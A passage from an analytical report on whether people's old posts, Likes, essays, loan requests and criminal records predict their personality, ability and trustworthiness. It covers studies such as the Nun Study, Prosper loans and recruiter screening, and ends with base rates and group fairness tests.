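Guessing the average for everyone gives a smaller error than the models do for all five traits. The two samples overlap but are not identical, so the last column could be slightly off, but it can be checked against the errors of the random guesses. When guesses are spread evenly from 1 to 7, their expected squared error is 3 (the variance of the guesses), plus the variance of the real scores, plus the squared distance between the real average and 4. For openness, the squared error was 5.39 and the average in the other sample was 5.11. This leaves a variance of about 1.16 for the real scores, or a standard deviation of 1.08, close to the 1.11 in the table. The standard deviations calculated this way for the other four traits are also within 0.07 of the table and below the models'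 errors.

The models still had some information, since their ratings correlated positively with the self-reports. Much of the error came from ratings that were too low or too high for everyone. Both models underrated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overrated extraversion. For conscientiousness, a rough calculation from the published errors suggests that the average rating was about a point and a half too low on the seven-point scale. (The researchers note that the labels in the prompt differed from those on the questionnaire, which may explain part of the gap.)

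Someone with questionnaire scores for a few hundred similar users could correct this by shifting the ratings to the right average and shrinking them towards it. With correlations of 0.13 to 0.23, the typical error would then be only 1% to 3% smaller than if they had guessed the average for everyone. Someone reading one stranger's posts usually has no such scores, and would be closer to the truth on average by assuming that the stranger is ordinary.

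### Ten years of Likes

Marengo and Settanni looked much further back, but at Likes rather than writing. They selected 601 people with at least ten years of Likes on Facebook pages, sorted the pages into 1,231 categories, and used a program to form 20 topics from categories that tended to occur together. For each year, they correlated the number of Likes in each topic with the questionnaire scores from 2018.

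The correlations were small. People who were more open Liked slightly more pages about theatre, festivals and other culture (an average correlation of 0.11 over the ten years), and extraverts Liked more pages about nightclubs (0.12). The strongest average correlation was −0.15, between conscientiousness and Likes for musicians and entertainment. Neither agreeableness nor emotional stability had an average correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic.

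Conscientious people seem to have Liked fewer pages of nearly every kind. Conscientiousness had significant negative correlations with 16 of the 20 topics, including non-profit and political organisations. It also correlated −0.15 with the total number of Likes, as strongly as with any single topic, so the number of pages people Liked may have mattered more than the topics.

Most correlations changed little over the ten years, which Marengo and Settanni describe as remarkable stability, but their test was unlikely to detect changes in correlations this weak. They compared every pair of years and corrected for making 45 comparisons. With 601 people, and treating the years as separate samples, a correlation has to change by about 0.19 to be statistically significant. The strongest average correlation was only 0.15, so most of the correlations could have disappeared in the early years without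 the test detecting it.

The correlations with openness did change enough to pass the test. Seven topics and the total number of Likes correlated more strongly with openness in recent years than eight or nine years before the questionnaire. The earliest correlations were probably close to zero, because the test requires a sizeable change and the correlations for the strongest topics averaged only about 0.10. Marengo and Settanni suggest that open people keep looking for new interests, so their old ones are less informative about them. Another possible reason is that the average person had Liked only 26 pages in the earliest year, compared with 98 two years before the questionnaire.

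About 45% of the participants were also 25 or under in 2018, so they were 16 or under in the earliest year. Their youth makes the study a fairly demanding test of old data, and it is encouraging that Marengo and Settanni found any correlations that persisted. But predictions with correlations of 0.10 to 0.15 would place only 53% to 55% of people in the correct half, upper or lower, on a trait.

### What changes apart from the person

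An old post can mislead a reader because its writer has changed. Someone who joked online at 19 about never opening their mail may now pay every bill the day it arrives. The decay estimate accounts for this kind of change but not for construct drift, which has at least three separate causes.

Words change their meaning over time. "Triggered" was once mainly a clinical word for a reaction to reminders of trauma, and later became a joke about people who are easily annoyed. Someone who described himself as triggered in 2008 was probably reporting distress, but in 2017 he might have been sarcastic. A model that confuses the two meanings will misjudge how anxious the writer was.

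The way people use a platform also changes. In the Italian data, a Facebook user who Liked 50 pages a year was at about twice the average in 2009 and about half the average in 2016. Since conscientious people Like fewer pages, an equation that uses the number of Likes would score this user as low in conscientiousness in 2009 and high in 2016. Marengo and Settanni say that new features and changes in privacy settings and patterns of use could affect their results. Posting habits can also shift quickly. Users in the two-year study made about 40% fewer entries in the second year than in the first.

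Readers' standards also change, even when everybody still understands the words. In the early 2000s, many teenagers called a boring film "gay". A reader today may find this hostile and conclude that the writer is disagreeable. But so many people talked that way at the time that it was weak evidence of how agreeable a teenager was compared with his classmates. A language model trained mostly on recent text may also apply recent standards.

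One partial remedy is to compare Dana's 2012 posts only with other people's posts from the same forum and year. If everyone swore more or posted more in 2012, the comparison cancels that out. It doesn't help when a model misreads the differences between people in 2012, for instance because it misses one group's sarcasm but not another's.

### How well models read text from another time

Language models lose accuracy on text from periods they weren't trained on. *TimeLMs* (2022) tested models trained on tweets up to different dates. A model whose training data ended in early 2020 was up to 13.68% worse at predicting the words in tweets from late 2021. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), the decline over time was fastest for numbers and names, such as those of politicians whose positions had changed, but common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline because they are so frequent.

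These tests apply old models to newer text, whereas someone who gives a stranger's old comments to a current chatbot is applying a new model to older text. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) tested programs that moderate online comments. When they were trained on earlier comments and tested on later ones, their F1 score fell by up to 0.31, partly because of the pandemic. The loss was small or absent when the order was reversed. One explanation the study offers is that news stories build on older ones, so newer text still contains much of the old vocabulary.

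An equation fitted to Facebook posts in 2012 is therefore risky to use on posts from 2026, because its data didn't include the newer words. A current language model used on posts from 2012 was probably trained on plenty of text from that time. However, that study was about moderating comments, which is a different task from judging their writers, and its comments were much less than ten years apart.

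In the study by Peters and Matz, GPT-4 read Facebook updates in 2023 that were more than ten years old. The questionnaires were nearly as old as the updates, so personality change could have had only a small effect on accuracy. Any large loss of accuracy would have had to come from changes in words, customs and standards. GPT-4's ratings still correlated 0.31 with the self-reports, higher than the 0.17 in the Italian study of posts from 2016 to 2018.

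This comparison can't show that older posts are easier for models to interpret, because Peters and Matz had more updates per person and a much longer questionnaire, and their users wrote in a different language. Marengo and colleagues expect models trained on recent data to do better on current posts. But GPT-4's result suggests that ten years of construct drift doesn't ruin a model's ability to interpret posts. To measure the loss, researchers could test a current model on both the old Facebook updates and recent ones, with the same number of words per person and questionnaires from the same period as the posts.

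Old archives are also often incomplete. A comment such as "that's the dumbest thing I've read all week" may have been an affectionate reply to a friend's pun. A model reading the thread the week it was posted would have seen the pun too, but if the friend has since closed his account, a model reading it now would see only what looks like an insult.

Deletion can also remove evidence selectively. If careful people delete their rash old posts while careless people leave everything up, the surviving posts would make the difference between the two groups look larger than it was, which could even help a model judge conscientiousness today. But if people delete old posts mainly when they are looking for a job, someone who reformed ten years ago and forgot about an old account would look worse than someone who is still unreliable but tidied up last week. An employer can't tell from the archive which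 has happened. The Turin researchers collected all their data in 2018, so any posts and Likes that users had removed by then would be missing from their results too.

### The nuns' autobiographies

Some old texts have predicted their writers' lives well, over much longer periods than the internet has existed. The best-known of these texts come from the Nun Study, which followed members of an American Catholic order into old age. Before taking their vows in the 1930s, at about 22, sisters in Milwaukee each wrote a short account of their life on a single sheet of paper, and the convent archives kept these accounts.

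Snowdon, Kemper and colleagues (1996), in *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and Cognitive Function and Alzheimer's Disease*, scored 93 of these accounts for idea density, the number of ideas per ten words. One sister wrote an 18-word sentence about when and where she was born and baptised. A coder counted seven ideas in it, which gives 7 / 18 × 10, or 3.9. The sister with the highest scores had 8.6 ideas per ten words in her first sentence. The coder scored the last ten sentences of each account without knowing how the sister had fared later in life.

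About 58 years later, 35% of the sisters in the lowest third for idea density did poorly on a standard test of mental functioning, compared with only about 2% of the others, judging by the published odds ratio. Of the 14 sisters who had died, all five with Alzheimer's disease had low idea density, and none of the other nine did. Fourteen deaths is a very small sample, but *Cognitive underpinnings of multidimensional Japanese literacy* cites a study of medical school admission essays that also linked idea density at about age 22 to mental functioning in later life.

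Differences in the sisters' circumstances are unlikely to explain much of this. They belonged to the same order, and *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer’s disease from spontaneous speech in German* describes the group as remarkably homogeneous. Snowdon and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the 85 sisters who had bachelor's degrees and had mostly worked as teachers.

Idea density seems to measure ability, not personality. Snowdon and colleagues summarise earlier research linking it to vocabulary, general knowledge and education. It also appears more stable than personality. When 47 surviving sisters wrote new autobiographies in 1995, their idea density correlated 0.73 with that of their accounts from the 1930s, while the retest correlations for personality over 50 years were around 0.2. The survivors were probably healthier than the rest, which may have raised the 0.73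 figure somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that old writing is a much better guide to how well someone uses language than to how organised or anxious they are.

*Positive emotions in early life and longevity* (2001), a later study of the same order, scored 180 autobiographies for emotional content, which is closer to personality. Between the ages of 75 and 95, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high for the quarter of sisters who had expressed the least positive emotion as for the quarter who had expressed the most. A cheerful temperament is one possible explanation, but the convent had asked for "edifying events", and a sister writing weeks before her vows had good reason to sound happy. The researchers could predict survival without knowing whether the cheerfulness was genuine or lasting, so the prediction doesn't show that it was either.

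### What 11-year-olds wrote

In 1969, thousands of British children born in the same week of 1958 wrote a short essay at school imagining their life at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used 10,511 of these essays, which averaged about 250 words. He turned each essay into an embedding and added more than 500 other measures, including vocabulary, readability and spelling errors. He then trained several kinds of model to predict the children's test scores and later lives, and tested the models on children left out of the training data.

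The essays predicted 57% of the variation in general mental ability at 11, a correlation of about 0.75. This is close to the 62% that teachers' assessments predicted. The essays predicted reading ability almost as well at 16 (58% of the variation) as at 11 (59%).

The same model, reading the same pages, predicted temperament and behaviour far less well than ability. Its predictions explained 8% of the variation in motivation at school, 8% in outward problems such as aggression, and 3% in inward ones such as anxiety (correlations of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.17).

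The essays predicted 26% of the variation in how far the children had gone in education by age 33. Their parents' education predicted 12%, and a fuller description of their family background, including social class and how crowded their home was, predicted 18% to 19%. The essays therefore probably reflected more than the children's background, though they did reflect some of it, because a child's vocabulary and ambitions depend partly on the home. When Wolfram added the essays to the teachers' assessments, the prediction improved by only seven percentage points, so the teachers already knew most of what the essays revealed.

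Most surprisingly, the essays predicted over 10% of the variation in each of two Big Five traits at age 50, agreeableness and openness. That is a correlation of at least 0.32 after 39 years, while the decay estimate gave only 0.12 for childhood writing after seven years. Wolfram trained his models on thousands of essays, whereas the decay estimate starts from what a chatbot can infer without training, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

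Lasting characteristics that the estimate leaves out, such as sex and verbal ability, may well explain much of the rest. Boys and girls in 1969 often imagined different futures, and women tend to describe themselves as more agreeable than men do. Children with large vocabularies tended to get more education, which may lead them to describe themselves at 50 as curious and interested in ideas. A model could therefore predict agreeableness and openness fairly well from signs of sex and verbal ability, even if the children's personalities had changed a great deal. To find out how much this matters, researchers could check whether the essays still predict both traits among people of the same sex with similar test scores at 11.

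*Positive emotion expression at age 11 is associated with multiple well-being outcomes* made a similar check with essays by 436 of the same children. Those who expressed more positive emotion were more optimistic and more satisfied with life at 50, even after the researchers allowed for academic ability and social class in childhood. But they did not report more positive emotions at 50, even though that was what their essays had expressed, and they were not in better physical health.

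These texts were also much easier to compare than old posts. The nuns wrote at a similar age, the children wrote at the same age, and each group followed the same instructions, so differences between writers could not come from the choice of platform, topic or audience. A researcher applying the method to old forum comments would have to compare a 15-year-old's jokes about a video game with a 40-year-old's advice on mortgages.

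## Checking predictions of trustworthiness against later behaviour

The nuns' autobiographies predicted how long they would live, and the children's essays predicted how far they would go in education. Employers and lenders who read old posts usually want to know whether they can trust the writer. Trustworthiness is much harder to validate in practice than extraversion, although employers and lenders can in principle check their predictions against conduct, such as whether a borrower repays.

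### Why trustworthiness is hard to measure

Researchers have no agreed scale for trustworthiness. Much of the management literature divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity, as does *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025). On this view, an honest but clumsy surgeon is untrustworthy in the operating theatre. If trustworthiness instead means keeping commitments and not exploiting others, ability matters only when someone promises what they can't do.

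The Big Five traits cover parts of trustworthiness, since keeping commitments mostly reflects conscientiousness and treating others decently mostly reflects agreeableness. But a very conscientious person can still embezzle, and an agreeable one may forget to repay friends. The closest single trait is honesty-humility, from the HEXACO questionnaire. People who score high on it are reluctant to manipulate others or cheat for gain, though they can still miss payments because they are disorganised or broke. Honesty is also hard to measure with a questionnaire, because dishonest people have the most reason to give false answers.

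Conduct is a better standard for checking predictions of trustworthiness, but serious failures are rare and people hide them. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees steal from it, and the company catches 10. A perfect test would identify all 50, but judged against the company's records, it would appear to have wrongly accused 40 honest people. Its correlation with the records would be only 0.44. Predictions of extraversion are easier to check because extraverts talk to people every day, where others can see them.

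Trustworthy behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. Dana might repay every loan for 15 years and then default after losing her job. Someone who has never handled cash at work has had no chance to steal it there. A record of defaults or thefts therefore reflects money troubles and opportunity as well as character.

### Recruiters and Facebook profiles

About two in three recruiters report screening candidates on social media, according to Mönke, Roulin and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Social Media Assessments in Personnel Selection*. Whether this helps them choose better employees is a question of criterion validity, and one of the few direct tests comes from Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*

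Researchers saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students at a large American university who were looking for a job or about to start one. At career fairs and the university's career center, 86 recruiters each looked through about five profiles, without seeing a CV. They rated each student's suitability as an applicant and ten characteristics, including integrity, dependability and work ethic. About a year later, the researchers followed up with the students and got ratings of their work from 142 supervisors.

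The recruiters' ratings did not predict job performance. After the researchers corrected for error in the supervisors' ratings, suitability correlated −0.08 with overall performance, and the average of the ten characteristics correlated −0.14. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The lowest correlation, −0.21, was for the ratings closest to trustworthiness, a combined score for work ethic, dependability, integrity and maturity. It was statistically significant, but it was one of 15 correlations between five recruiter scores and three measures of performance, so it may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the recruiters' impressions were uninformative, not that better impressions predicted worse performance.

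The recruiters may have been picking up signs of a good student. Their combined score for work ethic, dependability, integrity and maturity correlated 0.24 with grades but only 0.08 with the students' own answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire. (The ratings also tended to favour women and white applicants.)

The study is weaker evidence against Facebook ratings than it looks. Supervisors gave nearly everyone high marks, with an average of 6.5 (apparently out of 7), which left little variation to predict. Cognitive ability still correlated 0.23 with overall performance, and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities) 0.31, but the conscientiousness questionnaire correlated −0.02, far below the 0.25 that Mõttus gives as typical. If the questionnaire didn't predict performance in this sample, a Facebook rating that works by detecting conscientiousness was unlikely to. The researchers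 also reached supervisors for only a third of the original students, and students whose supervisors had caught them lying would probably not have supplied those supervisors' phone numbers.

The recruiters may have read the profiles carelessly. In *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) tested whether a more careful procedure helps, using new recruiters and 81 of the same job seekers. Eighteen recruiters gave each person a single rating in whatever way they liked. Another 42 first took a 20-minute course on concentrating on work-related information. They then spent 15 minutes on each profile and rated five characteristics, including integrity and dutifulness, on scales with examples of low, moderate and high behaviour. Two trained recruiters rated each job seeker, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

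The careful ratings predicted people's behaviour at work no better than the quick ones. The correlation with how well people did their assigned work was 0.07 for the quick ratings and −0.06 for the careful ones. For how much people helped beyond their assigned work, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.22. The −0.22 isn't independent confirmation of the earlier negative result, because the job seekers and the supervisors' ratings came from the same study.

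Even trained recruiters hardly agreed with each other, with the reliability of their ratings ranging from 0.13 for stress tolerance to 0.33 for written communication. Each recruiter's ratings of the five characteristics were also correlated, as if they were all based on one general impression. Averaging such noisy ratings from ten recruiters might reveal a weak signal that averaging two would miss, but few employers would assign ten people to read one profile.

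In another part of the same research, profanity, drinking, drug use and sexual content consistently lowered recruiters' ratings. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Becton and colleagues (2017) that tested whether some of this content is related to misconduct at work. Of 146 students, 49% had profanity on their profiles and 58% had something involving alcohol or drugs, but neither was related to how much misconduct at work they admitted to. People may not admit to misconduct, so this is weak evidence that such posts are harmless, but it gives employers no reason to treat swearing as a sign of dishonesty.

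Zhang and colleagues attribute these recruiters' failure mainly to the profiles, which contained little information relevant to work. If they are right, a language model reading the same profiles would have the same problem. It might still do better than the recruiters, because it can read every post without getting tired and need not see the photographs.

Job interviews contain more such information. Among the trained models described earlier, the best correlated 0.53 with self-reports, which would imply a correlation of only about 0.13 with job performance if conscientiousness were the only link. Interview answers may reveal other useful things, such as relevant knowledge, so the real figure could be higher. But the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a purpose-built model used simulated interviews, so it couldn't measure how people behave once they have the job. Measuring that would require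 a study like Van Iddekinge and colleagues', in which an employer stores the model's scores, hires without looking at them, and compares them with performance a year or two later.

### Words and repayment

Whether someone repays a loan is a clearer outcome than a supervisor's opinion. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) studied Prosper, an American website where people ask strangers for loans. Between April 2007 and October 2008, borrowers there could explain their request in their own words in a text box. The researchers used the text of the 19,446 funded requests to predict which borrowers would default within three years, and about 35% did.

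They turned the text into counts of 1,052 common words and word pairs, plus measures such as its length and spelling mistakes. They combined five statistical models and tested the combination on loans it had not been trained on. To measure accuracy, they paired borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid, and calculated how often the model rated the defaulter as the higher risk. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

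The text alone ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% for the borrowers' financial and demographic details and about 72.6% for both together. The details included the interest rate, which lenders had set after seeing the request, so the improvement from adding the text means that lenders had not fully used the information in it. If the scores are normally distributed, 66.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the text score and default.

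This is some of the best evidence that a person's own words can predict whether they keep a commitment, but it is less clear that the words reveal character. Borrowers who later defaulted wrote more about hardship, their families and God, and pleaded more with lenders. Someone who mentions medical bills may default because of those bills. Most of these loans also came due during or just after a severe recession, when many honest people lost their jobs.

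Netzer and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two invented borrowers who both want $2,000 for a roof. One describes himself as hard-working, mentions his wife and sons, asks for help and promises to repay. The other explains that the roof is leaking and that she pays her bills on time. Judging by the words alone, the first is about eight times as likely to default. An explicit promise to repay was therefore, if anything, a sign of higher risk. The researchers found that defaulters' requests resembled the writing of liars, but they do not think the borrowers were necessarily lying. The borrowers may have doubted that they could repay.

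The sample includes only people who got loans, and what they wrote helped determine whether they got them. Rice Business' *What's in a Story?* describes research in which borrowers' unverifiable stories swayed lenders and lowered interest rates. Lenders had probably turned away some of the least convincing writers, so the text might predict default better or worse among all applicants than in this sample.

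A loan request is also very different from an old forum comment, because the borrower writes it for the lender, about the loan, when the lender has to decide. Dana's 2016 comments about motorcycles would contain far less about whether she can afford a repayment in 2026. But she wrote them herself, which is an advantage now that borrowers can have a chatbot write their requests. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, a 2026 paper, simulates how this affects lending by having ChatGPT rewrite old loan descriptions from Prosper.

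Another well-known lending study, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), examined customers' "digital footprints" in 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivers first and bills later. The footprints consisted of ten signals that any shop can record, such as the customer's device, email provider, time of purchase and typing errors in the email address. None of these signals came from anything the customer had posted, so the study is not evidence about posts, though the term "digital footprints" may suggest that it is.

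The table shows the share of pairs that each kind of information ranked correctly in the two studies.

| Information | Prosper loans (Netzer and colleagues) | Furniture purchases (Berg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial details or credit score | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| Text or digital footprint alone | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Both | 72.6% | 73.6% |

When Berg and colleagues tested the footprint on purchases outside the data used to fit the model, its result fell to 68.3%, the same as the credit score's. That is still impressive for ten facts that cost nothing to collect. Combining the two scores helped so much because they correlated only about 0.10.

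Some of the signals plausibly reflect habits. Customers who came from a price comparison site defaulted about half as often as those who clicked on a search advertisement, perhaps because they were more likely to plan their purchases than to buy on impulse. Other signals mostly reflect income. iPhone users defaulted less often than Android users, and the researchers point out that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. A lender can profit from using that signal, but owning a cheaper phone is hardly evidence of weak character.

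### How language models decide whom to trust

Unlike a model trained on repayment records, a chatbot asked whether a stranger is trustworthy has to rely on the characteristics it associates with trustworthiness. Lerman and Dover studied these associations by giving five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, descriptions of invented people. The descriptions suggested high or low ability, benevolence and integrity, and varied the person's age, gender and religion.

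The models then made a decision about the person. In one scenario they chose how much to lend to a business owner, and in another how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The other three scenarios involved a manager, a charity founder and a trip guide. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

The models trusted broadly the same kinds of people as the human participants did, but their decisions depended much more on the descriptions. In the babysitter scenario, GPT-5's rating of the sitter's honesty correlated 0.80 with the hours it allowed, compared with 0.43 for humans. In the loan scenario, the correlation between perceived ability and loan size was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for humans. Part of this gap comes from the design, since each model answered many times while every human answer came from a different person with different habits.

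Humans also tended to see a capable person as kind and honest, whereas the models rated these qualities more independently. A chatbot's profile may therefore rate someone high on ability and low on integrity, which would look like careful judgment even if the integrity rating were wrong.

Lerman and Dover's experiment can't show whether a model's trust in someone predicts how that person later behaves, because they invented the borrowers and babysitters and so had no conduct to check the decisions against. Their results do show what makes a model trust someone, and some of it is troubling. Most of the models would lend about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, even though the experiment varied gender separately from the three qualities.

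The loan requests on Prosper suggest that such judgments could go wrong when people vouch for their own integrity. The models rate people as more trustworthy when they show signs of integrity, such as a borrower mentioning God, hard work and a promise to repay. On Prosper, several of those signs were associated with default. This problem is only a possibility, because a current model may well discount self-praise, and Lerman and Dover's descriptions were not written by the people they described.

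Researchers could easily test whether a current model can predict trustworthiness. They could give it the old Prosper loan requests, ask how likely each borrower is to repay, and compare its answers with whether they did. Willison wanted to judge whether a stranger argues in good faith. To test that, researchers could have a model rate forum users' good faith from their early comments and check whether moderators later warned or banned them.

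### Looking for something rare

A test that predicts conduct fairly well can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because untrustworthy people are usually a small minority. The share of a population that has the trait being tested for is called the base rate.

If 50 of 1,000 people are untrustworthy, a test that flags 70% of untrustworthy people and 20% of trustworthy people will flag 35 untrustworthy people and 190 trustworthy ones. About 84% of the people it flags are therefore trustworthy.

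| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Trustworthy | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The correlation between the test's verdict and the truth is

(35 × 760 − 190 × 15) / √(50 × 950 × 225 × 775) ≈ 0.26

The test classifies 79.5% of people correctly, whereas trusting everyone would be correct 95% of the time. Its results are still informative, because a flagged person has about a 16% chance of being untrustworthy, roughly three times the average, compared with about 2% for a cleared person.

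The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the next table shows for the same test. The last row uses the default rate on Prosper.

| Untrustworthy people per 1,000 | Caught | Trustworthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who are trustworthy | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 97% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 84% | 0.26 |
| 350 | 245 | 130 | 35% | 0.49 |

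The correlation changes from row to row even though the test separates the two groups equally well, so it is risky to compare correlations for rare and common outcomes. In the study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, only 4.1% of the former students had resigned from their first job. The researchers adjusted the correlations with resignation to what they would be if half had left, and the correlation for the recruiters' overall ratings was still about zero.

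The test in the example is much better than an ordinary text score, although its correlation of 0.26 may look similar. If its underlying scores are normally distributed, it would rank about 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.7% for the text on Prosper. A test as accurate as the Prosper text that also cleared 80% of trustworthy people would catch only about 20 of the 50 untrustworthy ones, and 90% of the roughly 210 people it flagged would be trustworthy. A score that correlates 0.3 with trustworthiness as a continuous trait would be about as bad at finding the least trustworthy 5%.

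Setting a stricter threshold for flagging people doesn't help much. If the test with Prosper's accuracy cleared 97% of trustworthy people, it would flag about 34 people, only 5 of whom would be untrustworthy.

Whether such a test is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. In the original example, rejecting everyone it flags turns away more than five trustworthy people for each untrustworthy one, or more than nine with the accuracy of the Prosper text. A bank might accept that if one fraudster costs it as much as ten good customers bring in. If being flagged only leads to a call to a previous employer, mistakes do much less harm, provided that the caller doesn't assume the test was right.

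### How a criminal record loses its value

These examples treat the evidence as current. Criminal records are the best source for seeing how negative evidence ages, because the police keep recording what people do afterwards. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) used the records of more than 88,000 people whom police in New York State arrested for the first time as adults in 1980.

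For each later year, they calculated what share of the people who had stayed free of arrest until then were arrested that year. This share falls the longer people go without an arrest, and eventually drops below the arrest rate for all New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many years that took.

| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
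| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

An employer who learns that a 28-year-old committed a burglary at 18 and has not been arrested since should therefore consider him no riskier than a randomly chosen 28-year-old. But the general population includes people with recent arrests and long records. When the risk for people with an old arrest fell to that of the general population, it was still around 10% a year, while for people who had never been arrested it was below 3% at every age studied.

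Blumstein and Nakamura therefore made a second, stricter comparison with people who had never been arrested. The risk of arrest for people with a record came very close to that of the never-arrested group but was still slightly higher after 20 years. How long a record matters depends on how much extra risk an employer accepts. If an employer accepts five extra percentage points a year, a record stops mattering 4.8 years after a property crime at 18 and 8.0 years after a violent one. The true periods are probably somewhat longer, because some of the people who seemed to stay clean may have been arrested in another state.

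Other studies mostly agree that people with old criminal records come to resemble people without records in their risk of offending, but they differ on how long this takes. *Megan Kurlychek*, a Crime and Justice Research Alliance profile of the criminologist, summarises a study in which the two groups became similar after six to seven years but never quite matched. *Enduring risk?* (2007), which used police contacts of people born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942, found little or no difference between those with only old records and those with none. *The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) found that young first offenders in the Netherlands took about ten years to resemble people without convictions.

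A group's average risk of another arrest can fall a long way without anyone changing. Imagine 100 people with a first arrest, of whom 50 have a 30% chance of another arrest each year and 50 have a 2% chance. At first the average risk is 16%. After seven years, only about 4 of the high-risk people have avoided another arrest, compared with 43 of the others, and the average risk among those who have is about 4%. Seven years without an arrest are therefore evidence that someone was low-risk from the start. Real people also mature, which lowers the risk further.

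*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rule for background checks, called the reset principle. It requires an estimate of the person's risk on the day of the check, not on the day of their last contact with the justice system. An assessment that ignores the years in between leaves out some of the best evidence available.

The same rule makes sense for posts. If Dana wrote abusive comments in 2014 and hundreds of civil ones since, the civil ones should count in her favour, as years without an arrest do for an ex-offender. A model can take them into account if it reads her whole history with the dates attached, but not if someone has asked it to find her worst comments. If she abandoned the account in 2014, it doesn't show how she behaved afterwards. Her silence means only that she stopped posting there, whereas an ex-offender's clean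 years mean that the police recorded no arrests in that time.

The number of years doesn't carry over to posts, because a typical text score is much weaker evidence to begin with. A robbery arrest raises the estimated risk of another arrest several times over, so that risk has a long way to fall. By the earlier estimate for a 30-year-old, a typical text score loses only about a fifth of its validity in seven years.

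People first arrested at 16 took longer to match their peers than people first arrested at 20, because those who start offending early are more likely to persist. The arrest figures therefore don't support forgiving youthful misconduct sooner, even though personality changes a lot at that age. But hostile comments at 16 are far more common than robberies, so they probably don't identify a persistent minority in the same way.

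The comparison fits best when a post describes something its writer did. If Ben boasted in 2015 about padding his expenses, an employer has a dated report of dishonest conduct and can reasonably ask what he has done since. The report is much less reliable than an arrest record, though, because nobody investigated it and he may have made it up to amuse his friends.

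## Testing whether errors fall unevenly across groups

A test that wrongly flags 20% of trustworthy people might flag 10% of those who grew up speaking English and 30% of those who learned it later. The overall rate would be 20% whether or not the groups differed, so finding the difference requires measuring the error rate for each group separately.

### Three ways to compare groups

*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as psychological testing does, as systematic error that affects one group's scores differently from another's. Fairness is a question of values, such as whether an employer should be reading people's old posts at all. A difference between group averages does not prove bias. For example, an accurate tape measure will show that men are taller than women on average.

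Suppose an employer has a model read posts by 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 people who write in a second language, then shortlists everyone the model rates as trustworthy. In each group, 800 people would be honest and keep their commitments at work.

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy people shortlisted | 600 of 800 (75%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Untrustworthy people shortlisted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
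| Everyone shortlisted | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |
| Share of the shortlist who are trustworthy | 88% | 91% |

The simplest test compares overall shortlisting rates, which are 68% for native speakers and 53% for second-language writers. A second test compares people with the same trait level. A trustworthy native speaker has a 75% chance of making the shortlist and an equally trustworthy second-language writer has a 60% chance, which is measurement bias. A third test checks whether the same result predicts the same conduct in both groups. Here it doesn't quite, because shortlisted second-language writers are slightly more trustworthy than shortlisted native speakers.

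These comparisons can give different results. Suppose the model shortlisted 75% of trustworthy people and 40% of untrustworthy people in both groups, but only 600 of the 1,000 second-language writers were trustworthy. The model would have no measurement bias, but only 74% of the 610 second-language writers it shortlisted would be trustworthy, compared with 88% of the shortlisted native speakers. This gap is unavoidable when the share of trustworthy people differs between groups and the model makes errors at the same rates in both, so anyone who calls a score unbiased should say which comparison they made.

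### The four-fifths rule

Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, if one group's overall selection rate is less than four fifths of another's, that is initial evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately screens out a group. In the first example, the ratio is 53 / 68, or 0.78, just under the limit.

Passing the rule doesn't show that the inferred traits are valid. An employer who shortlisted people by tossing a coin would have a ratio of about 1 and pass without learning anything about them. The employer in the second example would also pass, with a ratio of 61 / 68, or 0.90, whether or not its model measured trustworthiness.

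Booth and colleagues applied the rule to mock video interviews with 511 students. At least three trained raters judged each student's personality and hireability, and the researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from the students' words, voices and facial movements. When they selected the top 10% by the raters' hireability scores, they took equal shares of women and men. When they used the model's predictions, they took 11% of women and 8% of men, a ratio of 0.70. By a rough calculation, that is 36 women and 15 men, and replacing two of the women with men would have raised the ratio above 0.80, so a small employer could pass or fail the rule by luck.

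The model also exaggerated the differences between women and men. The raters scored women 0.34 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, and the model scored them 0.61 higher. For extraversion, the gap was 0.09 in the raters' scores and 0.49 in the model's.

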